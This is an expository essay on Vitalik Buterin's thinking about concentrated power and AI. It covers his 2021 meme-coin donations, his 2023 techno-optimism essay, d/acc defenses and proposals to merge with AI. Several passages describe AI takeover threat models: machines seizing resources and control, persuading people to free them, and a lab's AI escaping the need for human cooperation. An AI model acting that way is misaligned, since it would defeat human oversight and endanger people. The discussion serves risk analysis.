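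Buterin gave Wiblin another example, in which a majority legally exhausts a minority's funds. Quadratic voting lets people buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number they buy, so that a minority with more at stake can outvote an indifferent majority. If 90 people buy one vote each to persecute ten others, together they pay 90 units. The ten can win by buying ten votes each, but together they pay 1,000 units. Whoever controls the agenda can keep calling the vote until the ten can no longer afford to win.

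### Decentralization as a barrier

In 2016 Buterin recommended decentralization to AI researchers because separate teams would catch one another's errors. By 2020 he considered it naive to value decentralization only as protection against technical failure. He cited a photograph of a conference panel whose members controlled 90 percent of Bitcoin's computing power. Miners who know each other might collude, a risk that people concerned only with faulty equipment would have no reason to consider.

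Even so, Buterin thought that five companies would find it much harder to plan an attack than to agree on something harmless. They might quarrel over the spoils, feel ashamed or fear that an employee would expose them. The victims could also leave. When a group took over the blockchain Steem, its users copied the software and started a new network called Hive, where they deleted most of the coins used to vote for the takeover. Buterin also recommended measures that make collusion harder from the start, such as secret ballots, which prevent voters from proving to a briber how they voted. Some of his remedies need a strong authority, as with laws against price-fixing, which only a state can enforce.

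The rationalist community had given Buterin arguments for dividing power as well as for a singleton. In *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017), he quoted Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex on the "rookie mistake" of putting a bad system under another system's control and simply trusting that the second won't go bad too. Alexander's cautious alternative was to have several systems with different aims check one another, in the hope that they would fail in different places, and to leave people free to exit. Buterin proposed governing blockchains this way, with developers, coin holders, users and established norms all having some influence.

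Buterin accepted some uses of concentrated power. In a 2019 essay on free speech, which quotes Yudkowsky's rule that a bad argument "Does not get bullet", he criticized the power of large cryptocurrency exchanges but defended their decision to drop a currency whose promoter he considered a fraud. He argued that one can think a concentration of power does more harm than good and still want its holders to use it well while it lasts. When Wiblin asked whether the world might need a central authority and some luck in who runs it, Buterin said such criticisms of decentralization were worth taking seriously, because voters have little reason to form correct opinions on public questions and some people know much more than others.

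Buterin thought complete coordination, which a singleton is meant to provide, would be ideal, but he called it "likely unachievable" and warned of the dangers on the way there. He feared a small group cooperating closely while everyone else is left out, and a laboratory that builds an advanced AI to stop all its rivals is such a group. He didn't apply the argument to AI in either essay, and some of his barriers would be weak against it because they work largely by making conspirators depend on one another. A laboratory whose AI could replace its staff and allies would have fewer people to persuade and fewer who could expose it, and an AI acting for itself might not need anyone's cooperation.

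## The meme-coin windfall of May 2021

In his 2020 essay on coordination, Buterin warned about small groups that gain power over everyone else. By May 2021 he had that kind of power over a market worth billions of dollars, because strangers had sent him half of a cryptocurrency they had created as a joke. He destroyed most of it and gave nearly all the rest to two organizations, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had never raised more than $3.3 million in a year.

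### Why strangers sent him their coins

A meme coin is a cryptocurrency token based on a joke, and its price depends on attention. Dogecoin was the first big one. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2021, Buterin recalled putting about $25,000 into it around 2016 and wondering how to explain this to his mother. When Elon Musk began talking about the coin, its price rose from under one cent to about seven cents in a day. Buterin then sold half of his holding for $4.3 million and gave the money to GiveDirectly.

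In August 2020, someone using the name Ryoshi launched an imitation called Shiba Inu (SHIB). Ryoshi said he had given half of all SHIB to Buterin (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*). He wrote in a mock technical paper that there is "no greatness without vulnerability", and that the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell.

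Anyone can send tokens to a known Ethereum address, and its owner can't refuse them. Buterin was already rich in ether and seemed to have no reason to sell, so SHIB's makers could treat half the supply as permanently out of circulation. The SHIB website described his tokens as "burned", according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*. The makers could also advertise him as an owner. Eric Wall, a Swedish cryptocurrency trader quoted in DL News' *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze*, said that many projects do this hoping that Buterin will make a coin look legitimate by interacting with it in any way. The makers of two other dog-themed coins, Akita Inu (AKITA) and Dogelon Mars (ELON), also sent him half their tokens.

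A project called Tellor had earlier put about $50,000 of its tokens in Buterin's wallet. Its supporters then announced on Twitter that he was one of them, so he publicly sold the tokens. The makers of SHIB sent theirs to a different wallet, which was hard for him to access.

Buterin's SHIB was worth more than $1 billion on paper once the price of a token passed about $0.000002. In spring 2021 the price rose nearly 900 percent in two weeks as Binance and other large exchanges listed the coin, and it peaked at $0.00003791 on 10 May, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021). At that price his holding was worth about $19 billion. He later remembered the figure as $7 billion, which fits the lower price of the following week.

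### Getting into the wallet

Whoever knows a wallet's private key, a secret number of nearly 80 digits, controls everything in the wallet. Buterin kept this one "cold", meaning its key had never been on a computer connected to the internet. He had written down two numbers that added up to the key, so a thief who found only one would have learned nothing useful. He carried one on a piece of paper, and the other was in Canada, which pandemic travel rules made hard to reach.

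When Buterin realized what the tokens might be worth, he phoned his family. In a March 2026 post on X, reported in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026), he wrote that his stepmother went into his closet in Canada and read out the number there. He typed it into a new laptop from Target, entered the other number, and added the two.

The same wallet held 325,000 of Buterin's own ether, worth over $1 billion, which would no longer be safe there once he used the wallet's key on an ordinary computer. He first had to move the ether to a new wallet that required several people to approve each payment. He worried that a bug or his own mistake would lose it all, so he checked some of the new wallet's code and wrote his own program for confirming payments. After two days of preparation, he put the old key on his main computer and began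 to sell the meme coins.

### Where the tokens went

On 12 May, Buterin sold 660 billion SHIB and smaller amounts of AKITA and ELON on Uniswap, an Ethereum program for exchanging tokens. He also withdrew 13,291 ether that was serving as trading stock there. The Block put the total from the sales and the withdrawal at 15,719 ether, or about $63 million, so the sales brought in only about 2,400 ether, less than $10 million. The amount he withdrew is within one ether of his gift to GiveWell. The Block did not report who had deposited that ether on Uniswap.

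Buterin gave away 16,342 ether in all, at least 623 more than he had just raised, so about $2.5 million of it must have been ether he already owned.

| Date | Recipient | What Buterin sent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | GiveWell | 13,292 ether |
| 12 May | MIRI | 1,050 ether |
| 12 May | Methuselah Foundation (longer life) | 1,000 ether and some ELON |
| 12 May | CryptoRelief (COVID-19 in India) | 500 ether and 50.7 trillion SHIB |
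| 12 May | Charter Cities Institute (new cities with their own laws) | 500 ether |
| 12 May | Gitcoin (grants to Ethereum projects) | 49 trillion AKITA |
| 16 May | Nobody: he destroyed the tokens | 410 trillion SHIB |
| After 16 May | FLI | about 45.6 trillion SHIB |

Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had started CryptoRelief on 24 April, when COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day in India. Buterin sent it nearly $400,000 in another token the same day, before he did anything with the meme coins.

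He destroyed the 410 trillion SHIB by sending them to an address that nobody has the key to. In a note attached to another transaction, he asked makers of such coins to give them directly to charities. "I don't *want* to be a locus of power of that kind," he wrote. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin burns 90% of his Shiba Inu tokens*, he also had practical reasons: he did not want to keep SHIB in his wallet for security reasons, and he wanted to end speculation about what he would do next. But his note about his own power is consistent with what he had said about concentrated power since 2014. In the podcast a few weeks later, he said he hoped to separate the idea of public goods from the idea that "one central organization" could know what is good for the public and impose it.

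He also wrote in the note that he would send the last tenth of his tokens to a charity he had not yet chosen. Like CryptoRelief, the charity would try to prevent large-scale loss of life, but with a longer-term outlook. By the time of the podcast he had sent the tokens, but he would not name the recipient because he thought it wanted to announce the gift itself. He therefore sent the tokens to FLI within about three weeks of the note.

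### Half of what?

Reports of the event disagree because they use "half" and "90 percent" for different totals. SHIB had a supply of about 1,000 trillion tokens, and Buterin received slightly over half. *Shiba Inu 'whale' wallet worth billions is scrutinized* (Regan and Kharif, 2021) says "more than half". CoinDesk reported that he burned 90 percent of his holdings, but the note it quotes refers to 90 percent of the *remaining* tokens, those left after his gift to CryptoRelief. If the 410 trillion tokens he burned were 90 percent of what remained, the other 10 percent was about 45.6 trillion. ForkLog gave it as 70 trillion, which doesn't fit its own figure for the burn.

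| Use | SHIB tokens | Share of his holding |
|---|---|---|
| Sold on 12 May | 0.66 trillion | 0.1% |
| CryptoRelief | 50.7 trillion | 10% |
| Destroyed | 410 trillion | 81% |
| FLI | about 45.6 trillion | 9% |
| Total | about 507 trillion | 100% |

Buterin said on the podcast that he donated 20 percent and "dumped" 80, which agrees with this count if by "dumped" he meant burned. The burn permanently removed about 41 percent of all SHIB, not half, as DL News reported. In Malwa's account of the 2026 post, Buterin "split the remainder in half" between CryptoRelief and FLI. The remainder was the roughly 96 trillion SHIB he had neither sold nor burned, about a fifth of what the makers had sent him.

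### Why paper value isn't money

To find the paper value of a holding, people multiply the number of tokens by the price in the latest trade. That price is good for the next small sale, but a large sale pushes it down. On Uniswap the fall follows a formula. Sellers trade with a pool of two currencies, and the program sets the price so that the two amounts multiplied together stay constant. Suppose a pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars. A seller who adds *d* tokens raises the token side to *x* + *d*, so the dollar side has to fall to *xy*/(*x* + *d*). Leaving fees aside, the seller receives the difference:

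*y* − *xy*/(*x* + *d*) = *yd*/(*x* + *d*).

The fraction *d*/(*x* + *d*) is always less than 1, so no seller can receive more than *y* dollars, however many tokens they sell. In a pool of 10 trillion tokens and $100 million, the quoted price is $0.00001 per token, and sellers receive the following amounts.

| Tokens sold at once | Value at the quoted price | Money received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $10 million | $9.1 million |
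| 10 trillion | $100 million | $50 million |
| 50 trillion | $500 million | $83.3 million |
| 500 trillion | $5 billion | $98 million |

After a sale of 50 trillion tokens, the quoted price would be 97 percent lower.

Buterin's gift to Gitcoin was a real example of this. The 49 trillion AKITA had a paper value of $443 million, but The Block estimated that they would sell for only about $5 million on Uniswap. By the formula, a pool containing slightly more than $5 million would pay that amount.

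The formula limits what a single sale into one pool can raise, but a seller who spreads the sales out can raise much more if buyers keep coming. In the example, suppose someone sells 1 trillion tokens a day, and each night new buyers bring the price back to where it was. After fifty days the seller has $455 million, instead of the $83 million from a single sale. The additional money comes from those buyers, so what the SHIB gifts would raise depended on how many people would keep buying the coin, which nobody could know in May.

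### How CryptoRelief sold its share

CryptoRelief's volunteers didn't know how to sell 50.7 trillion SHIB. Evgeny Gaevoy, head of Wintermute, a British firm that trades cryptocurrencies in bulk, offered to do it at cost. He thought he could recover at most about half of the tokens' paper value. Wintermute sold them in batches on company-run exchanges and decentralized ones like Uniswap. The selling continued until September, according to Gfinity Esports' *Here's How Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Charity Donation Has Been Spent So Far*.

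DL News saw a receipt showing that Wintermute passed on $463,898,925 in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. This was 45 percent of the gift's value when Buterin made it, which DL News put at $1.02 billion. The outlet also traced $1.5 million of the fund's money to a wallet of Alameda Research, the trading firm connected to the failed exchange FTX. But those transfers were made on 28 and 30 April, before CryptoRelief had any SHIB.

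Some investors were unhappy. SHIB fell by about 30 percent on the day of the gifts, and one investor wrote on the fund's chat server that people were watching their life savings melt. Buterin recalled that for every person who complained, ten were pleased to have helped humanity. He was describing messages sent to him, which may not represent everyone who lost money.

The fund spent the money slowly because Indian law restricts foreign donations. In January 2022 it sent $100 million back to Buterin, who, as a non-Indian, could distribute it faster and planned to use it for riskier COVID projects, according to CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022). By early 2023, $58 million had reached charities doing relief work.

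### How much FLI received

Malwa reported from the 2026 post that Buterin had expected FLI to cash out between $10 million and $25 million, but it cashed out about $500 million. Hindsight may have narrowed that range, since he said in the 2021 podcast that he'd had no idea whether the market would crash after $1 million or $10 million of sales, or might even yield $200 million.

Because CryptoRelief raised a similar amount, some people have taken the $500 million to be its money. MEXC's *Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift* claims that CryptoRelief, not FLI, made the famous sale. FLI's tax filings rule this out. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows that FLI's net assets rose from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.1 million a year later. If $500 million had been the total for both organizations, FLI's share would have been only about $36 million. Malwa's headline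 makes the opposite mistake by calling the whole $1 billion an AI policy war chest, since about half went to CryptoRelief.

The filings also show why some accounts, including InfluenceWatch's, value the gift at $665.8 million, while Buterin puts it at about $500 million. Intellispect, a website that republishes the figures, lists $665,882,523 in noncash contributions to FLI in 2021. A charity records donated property at its value on arrival and reports a loss if it sells the property for less. FLI reported losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022. Subtracting the 2021 losses from the noncash contributions leaves $542.3 million, and subtracting both years' losses leaves $452.3 million. The published totals don't separate losses on SHIB from losses on anything FLI bought with the proceeds, but the true proceeds probably lie near or between these two figures, and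 Buterin's $500 million is about midway.

FLI received roughly $0.000011 per token and CryptoRelief $0.000009, a difference of about a fifth. FLI realized about 75 percent of the recorded value and CryptoRelief about 45 percent, but most of that gap comes from the dates of the valuations. If FLI's noncash contributions were almost all SHIB, it recorded its tokens at about $0.0000146 each, after the price had fallen, while DL News valued CryptoRelief's at about $0.0000201.

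Wintermute's role is documented only for CryptoRelief, and the published totals from FLI's filings do not show who sold FLI's tokens. FLI reported $78,046 in investment management fees in 2021 and about $1.5 million for other outside services. Even if both amounts had gone entirely to traders, they would have been about 0.3 percent of the proceeds, though a trading firm can also profit from the prices at which it trades.

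The sales suggest that the burn deprived charities of some money. Two organizations raised nearly $1 billion from 96 trillion tokens, and Buterin destroyed more than four times as many. Selling those tokens would not have raised four times as much, because the extra sales would have lowered the price for everybody. The burn may have helped the two charities by assuring buyers that he would never sell the tokens he destroyed. He told Fridman that he could probably have done better by talking more with traders, but that he might have missed the chance if he had hesitated, since the whole cryptocurrency market crashed a few days after many of the gifts.

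### Accident and choice

A gift of $10 million to $25 million would have been three to eight times what FLI had raised in its best earlier year, which is generous but not extraordinary for a donor as rich as Buterin. The actual gift became one of the largest ever made for work on existential risk because people kept buying SHIB through the summer, so its size doesn't show how strongly he believed in FLI's work.

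Buterin's ether donations are a better guide to his priorities than the meme coins, because he knew roughly what the ether was worth. GiveWell received 81 percent of it and MIRI 6 percent, slightly more than the Methuselah Foundation. If he later remembered correctly how much he had expected the meme coins to raise, he expected FLI to receive two to six times as much as MIRI and at most about half as much as GiveWell. He was treating AI risk as one serious cause among several, much as he had described his giving in 2019.

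The effective altruists who tried to reach Buterin before the gifts may not have affected his choices. According to the forum post *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion*, their effort began only between 7 and 10 May, and his father, the only relative they approached, was noncommittal. Buterin had already given profit from a meme coin to GiveDirectly without any such campaign, and he had supported MIRI and CryptoRelief before 7 May.

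The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a newer choice. It had shown Buterin a plan covering all the major existential risks, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, along with work on peace and on helping people find out what is true. He had asked in his note of 16 May only for a long-term approach to preventing mass death. The choice is good evidence that he cared about existential risk as a whole, but weaker evidence that he ranked an AI takeover first among those risks. FLI calls the donation "large and unconditional" and says it serves partly as an endowment, so the institute was free to change its plans.

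## The 2023 essay that accepts takeover risk and rejects a single controller

On 27 November 2023, two and a half years after his gift to FLI, Buterin explained his views on AI in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued the month before for faster technological progress and freer markets. Buterin later said the essay was also prompted by events that November at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose board had tried and failed to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. He also wanted to make sure that his beliefs about cryptocurrency and AI did not rest on incompatible assumptions.

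People who wanted faster AI and people who feared AI both praised the essay. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin about it for 80,000 Hours in 2024, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a popular account warning of extinction had ever recommended. Nielsen, writing two days after it appeared, observed that Buterin's position was not simply "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

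### Why he made an exception for AI

Buterin began with the benefits of technology. A chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips for the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the overall rise is much larger. He therefore thought that even a decade of delay would do great harm, and wrote that he argued for caution "with a heavy heart". He also thought that new technology often solves the problems caused by the previous generation of technology, provided people work at it. London's smog cleared and the ozone layer is recovering because governments, scientists and companies worked to fix them.

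One reader objected that this record is a poor guide to AI, because smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer had existed for years before anyone dealt with them, while humanity may get only one try with a superintelligent machine. Buterin's account of the danger supports the objection. He wrote that a nuclear war, an artificial pandemic or the worst climate change would leave islands of civilization that could rebuild, but a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors, even on Mars.

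Buterin thought AI might belong with the few cases in which a new kind of creature overtook an older one, as humans overtook monkeys. People who dismiss the danger usually compare AI to the printing press, the telephone and the wheel, which frightened many people and turned out well. He expected hostility for the reason MIRI and others had long given, that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seize resources and control. He added that nobody knows how to give AI a love of humanity that would hold up in unexpected situations.

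Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average, which he compared to a person's chance of dying from an injury or another non-biological cause. He also included a chart by Rob Bensinger of MIRI showing public figures' estimates, quite a few of which exceed 25 percent. These estimates are opinions about an unprecedented event. Buterin called the argument behind them speculative but took it seriously because it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

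### His own estimate

The essay doesn't give Buterin's own probability, but during 2023 he had put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at around 10 percent. In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours he lowered this to 8 or 9. He thought AI had improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, which made a disaster within five years seem less likely to him. He suspected that the earlier leap had come from companies discovering how much they could gain by spending more on training, a discovery they could make only once. Wiblin, the interviewer, was surprised, because the $100 million or so that GPT-4 was thought to have cost was far below what a large technology company could afford. Buterin also saw some signs that companies were being more careful, and he was pleased that the public had begun to hear about the danger.

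His first reason has not held up well. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has since found that frontier progress sped up from April 2024, about a month after the interview. If slower progress justified taking a point or two off the estimate, faster progress is a reason to add them back. Buterin gave no new percentage in his July 2025 essay on AI, though he said he expected superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027.

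Wiblin estimated the risk at about 10 percent, which he called almost the most inconvenient number possible, because the benefits of faster AI would clearly outweigh a risk of one in a thousand, while carrying on would be crazy if the risk were one in two. Buterin compared the situation to COVID-19, which he thought was so divisive because it was only moderately deadly. People would have ignored a flu and united against a disease that killed 45 percent of those infected.

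### Pets and permanent dictators

Buterin had two other fears, and both apply even if AI never kills anyone. One was that people would become pets. When he asked for examples of a future with superintelligent AI that people would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably alongside machines called Minds. Buterin pointed out that the Minds make all the important decisions. In *Star Trek* humans give orders to computers, but he didn't expect that arrangement to last, because societies that left decisions to faster, better-informed machines would outcompete those that didn't. The machines might also persuade people to free them. He asked readers to imagine being the slave of an eight-year-old and whether they could talk the child into signing a paper releasing them.

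His other fear was a dictatorship that nobody could end. Rulers of large empires could never watch everyone, and they depended on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country with robot armies that would never refuse to fire. He told 80,000 Hours that the Russian government already lets protests go ahead, identifies the participants with cameras and AI, and comes for them days or months later.

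### Objections to a single controller

Buterin wrote that many people who worry about AI end up proposing what amounts to a minimal world government for it. One plan was for a multinational consortium called MAGIC to build superintelligent AI on everyone's behalf. Another was a pivotal act, in which one AI would stop all other AI projects. He saw the appeal, since either plan might end the race, and a central body could more easily switch off a dangerous system.

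Buterin objected first that the body might keep its power forever. In the interview he called it "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". It would also have to be very strong to do its job. An AI slightly too weak to kill everyone could earn its makers trillions of dollars, or let a country take over the world, so many people would want to build one. Once an authority existed that could stop them all, every faction would try to capture it. For example, Buterin wants people to become more intelligent through genetic engineering, and he feared that opponents would use the authority to forbid it.

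He also asked whose government would be in charge. People might accept a world authority if they pictured their own government running it, so he suggested that they imagine choosing a major government at random, such as the American, Russian or Chinese one. Even the American government would be a gamble, since prediction markets at the time gave Donald Trump a 52 percent chance of being the next president and Joe Biden about 35 percent.

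States have similar doubts about one another. Several countries ban American technology partly because they fear American spying. Buterin therefore called distrust of authority a main motive in half of geopolitics rather than a libertarian oddity. The objection is practical as well as moral, because a state that expects a rival to control the central body has little reason to join it.

Buterin saw "far too many plans to save the world" that relied on giving a few people enormous power and hoping they would use it well. He saw OpenAI's board as a recent, small-scale example. Its job was to restrain a company that might endanger the world, but its five members acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves, and most of the staff sided with the billionaire the board had tried to remove.

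Buterin cited polls he had run that month as evidence that others agreed. Each asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or controlled by one group with a ten-year head start. He ran three versions on each of three platforms, with the group being a company, a government or an international body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

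Buterin thought this consistency made up for the small samples, but consistency doesn't correct for who answered. People who see his polls may share his suspicion of power, whichever platform they use. The question also didn't mention that somebody would have to impose a ten-year delay on every laboratory in the world. Buterin told Wiblin a few months later that a pause would probably require a good deal of global government. His respondents clearly disliked monopoly, but they may have disliked that kind of enforcement just as much.

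Nuclear weapons control is one encouraging precedent. Buterin thought the world had built an intrusive system that kept to its purpose and worked well. He attributed this to luck, because it is easy to draw a clear line around nuclear weapons, but he did not know where to draw one around AI.

### How a small lead can become a large one

Opponents of central control usually prefer what Buterin called polytheistic AI, a world in which many people, companies and countries own AIs and none can dominate the rest. He thought this was far healthier than central control by the standards of ordinary politics, but he doubted it would last.

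Buterin's doubts came partly from Ethereum. Several teams write the software that runs the network, and the community tries to stop any one version from controlling more than half of the network. Prysm, the most popular version, fell from over 70 percent to under 45, but only because people worked to reduce its share. Many other markets have turned into natural monopolies. He thought that once AIs were more powerful than humans, nobody would be able to push them back into balance.

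He also feared that AIs would grow faster than exponentially, which would widen any lead. The equations show how suddenly this could happen. Let *x* be an AI's capability, and suppose that two rivals start at 1.1 and 1.0. If each grows in proportion to its capability, then

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*, so *x*(*t*) = *x*₀e^(*rt*).

Both starting values grow by the same factor, so the leader stays exactly 10 percent ahead. A simple example of faster growth is

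d*x*/d*t* = *x*², so *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*).

The ratio of the leader to the follower is then

1.1(1 − *t*)/(1 − 1.1*t*).

This fraction's denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/1.1, or about 0.909, when the leader's capability becomes infinite and the follower's is only 11.

| Time | Follower | Leader | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
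| 0.9 | 10.0 | 110 | 11 |
| 0.909 | 11.0 | 11,000 | about 1,000 |

For most of this period the race looks close, and nearly all of the leader's advantage appears at the end. A real AI would run short of chips and electricity long before it became infinitely capable, but it might still get far enough ahead to take control before it ran short.

A lead widens if growth is proportional to a power of *x* above 1, and shrinks if the power is below 1. When growth is proportional to the square root of *x*, an AI that starts 10 percent ahead is only 1 percent ahead by the time its rival has grown a hundredfold. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues for something like this second case. He thinks that extra intelligence brings less than proportional returns, that physical limits slow the expansion of hardware, and that the gaps between competitors are narrow. On that view,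 many rival AIs are more likely than a single winner.

A narrow gap measured in months is weaker evidence of a stable balance than it seems. Under both of the first two equations, the follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay. In the example that ends in infinity, the follower is always 0.091 units of time behind, whether the leader is 10 percent ahead or a thousand times more capable. So even if open models, which anyone can download and run, always trail the best closed ones by the same number of months, the balance may not be stable. Stability depends on how much the leader can gain in that time, and with the acceleration that Epoch AI found, the same delay now covers a larger difference in ability than before.

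Changes of leader are better evidence for stability. The follower never overtakes the leader in any of these equations, so when one company passes another, the cause must be something the equations leave out, such as copying, extra spending or a new idea. Frequent changes would show that being ahead does not yet bring a decisive advantage. But that could still change once AIs do most of the research on their successors, the period that particularly worried Buterin.

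Even a stable balance would not have satisfied him. People could still end up as pets in a world with many superintelligent AIs.

### Building defenses

Buterin called his alternative d/acc, a play on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. The *d* stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He credited effective altruists with the underlying idea of differential technological development, which Bostrom had proposed in 2002, and gave it a more liberal and democratic emphasis.

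Buterin argued that places that are easy to defend tend to be freer. Switzerland could give its cantons great power and put major decisions to referendums partly because mountains protected it from invaders, while people on the open steppes had to conquer or be conquered. He wanted technology to make the rest of the world more like Switzerland. The kind of defense matters too, because a castle protects people but also gives its lord power over them. When Buterin restated d/acc in January 2025, he contrasted it with feudal lords and castles, according to Joe Chen's Chinese translation (2025).

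He had another reason to prefer defense to punishment. The grant program Gitcoin had once followed his suggestion to let users pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the feature. He concluded that communities find it much harder to act together against something bad than in favor of something good. With good defenses, they have less need to punish anyone. If vaccines arrive quickly, for instance, nobody has to go after people who spread a disease.

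Buterin divided the work into four areas.

| Area | Threat | Examples of defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and broken supply chains | Local solar power and food, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and artificial pandemics | Air filters, ultraviolet light, sewage testing, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks in which everyone can agree who the attacker is | Encryption, code with mathematical proofs of safety |
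| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who is at fault | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Biological defense was the area he had funded himself, through the COVID-19 funds that grew out of the meme coins. He thought many of the neglected measures required no coercion and at most $5 billion of public money. In the interview he imagined a plague that killed 45 percent of its victims and spread from each patient to 18 other people. Filters or ultraviolet light in every room might reduce that number to nine or fewer. In 2025 he suggested that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

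Dividing 18 infections by 18 leaves exactly one, and an outbreak dies out only if the number is below one. If clean air only halves transmission, as in his 2024 example, each patient still infects two others. The calculation also assumes that the measures don't overlap, though a patient in quarantine no longer benefits from office filters. The defenses would still slow any outbreak and save lives in ordinary flu seasons, so they are worth having even if fears about AI prove unfounded.

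Software may be the easiest thing to defend. At first an attacker with a superhuman bug-finding program would break into many systems. But if everyone has the program, developers can run it before they release their code, and attackers will find little left to exploit. Wiblin pointed out that this doesn't work for people, because nobody can rewrite human biology to fix a weakness found by a machine. Buterin replied that AI assistants could stand between people and the internet and warn them of dangers, as some cryptocurrency wallets already do. Wiblin was more worried about germs. Buterin's proposed defenses against those were clean air and, in the distant future, copying minds into computers.

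Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, was Buterin's favorite example of defense against falsehood. It rates a note by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. As he described it to 80,000 Hours, the program gives each user and each note two numbers and chooses them to fit the votes as closely as possible. In simplified form:

vote ≈ user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity).

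The last term accounts for votes that people cast out of political loyalty. Notes with high helpfulness appear under the post, so a note that only one side likes is unlikely to be shown. No authority decides what is true. Buterin acknowledged that during the war in Gaza many notes appeared a day late, after readers had made up their minds.

### Whether defense can be enough

The computer scientist Wei Dai accepted Buterin's framework but thought that AI itself favors attackers. He argued that AI will speed up research in every field, and that if even one field produces a weapon with no defense, it could destroy humanity. Buterin replied in the interview that strong defenses in one area can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, but he did not think that war as a whole clearly favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. His reply holds for weapons that leave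 survivors to adapt, but not if the first weapon of its kind can kill everyone. Buterin conceded that the transition could be dangerous even if defense wins in the end.

Other critics said that the program would take 50 years when humanity might have only 5. Buterin replied that superintelligence might arrive in 5, 50 or 500 years, so it made sense to prepare for all three. For the short term, he liked the British government's approach at the time, which was to learn how to evaluate AI models before regulating them heavily. He thought that governments that acted too early would make enemies and have less support when the danger was real. He admitted that there might be no clear warning of when to act.

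Critics also asked who would pay for defenses, since companies pursue profit and governments think about the next election. Buterin had no full answer. He knew from Ethereum that people often respond to his essays by describing what they were already doing as part of his vision, while changing perhaps 10 percent of their behavior. But after the essay, Entrepreneur First, a startup program, launched a course for founders of defensive companies. It offered living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

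### Merging with AI

Buterin admitted that filters, secure software and better voting don't solve the problem of superintelligent AI. He expected somebody to build one eventually unless a world government could watch every small group with a few computers. He thought people using keyboards could not keep up with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, so he proposed that people become superintelligent too.

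The process would begin with tools that keep people involved, such as a drawing program in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, and could cut the delay in communication between people and machines from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains through biology or upload their minds to computers. Buterin wanted an open-source movement to lead this work because he didn't want private companies reading and writing people's thoughts. He also thought this work would give AI developers something profitable to build, whereas the safety movement mostly told them to stop.

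Wiblin was skeptical because he expected dangerous AI within five or ten years and thought brain interfaces would take longer. He also doubted that a hybrid could compete, comparing it to a fast aircraft built around a living bird, where the bird would only slow the aircraft down. He argued that a pure AI would outpace one that had to wait for a human brain, and that the competition that had pushed people to adopt AI would push them to drop the human part.

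Buterin replied that intelligence is harder to define than speed. Much of it is handling other people, which humans evolved to do, and developers train AIs on huge amounts of human writing and video, so in a sense they already build AI around humans. This is a good reason to think that humans have something to contribute at first, but it doesn't show that they would still be useful to an AI that had learned everything it needed from them. Buterin agreed that competition might eventually select against consciousness itself. Wiblin asked whether the only solution was to ban pure AI and allow only human-AI hybrids. A worldwide ban would need the same sort of enforcement that Buterin feared.

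They also disagreed about how bad it would be to live as pets. Wiblin had enjoyed being a child in the care of adults he didn't fully understand, and could imagine enjoying it again. Buterin accepted that people differ on this, but pointed to the many millionaires who keep working when they could retire in comfort.

### From defense to a pause, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Buterin published a sequel, *d/acc: one year later*. An English version, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls the program "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". He now gave more attention to slowing AI down. In a passage quoted by Bitcoinist, he warned that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years and wrote that "we can't just accelerate the good, we also have to slow down the bad".

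He suggested two ways to do so. The first was legal liability for harm, which according to Coinlive would cover the people who use AI, the companies that offer it and the developers who build it. This approach fits Buterin's politics because no central planner has to decide in advance which systems are safe. But it works best for accidents after which a lawsuit is still possible, and it gives developers much less reason to guard against extinction.

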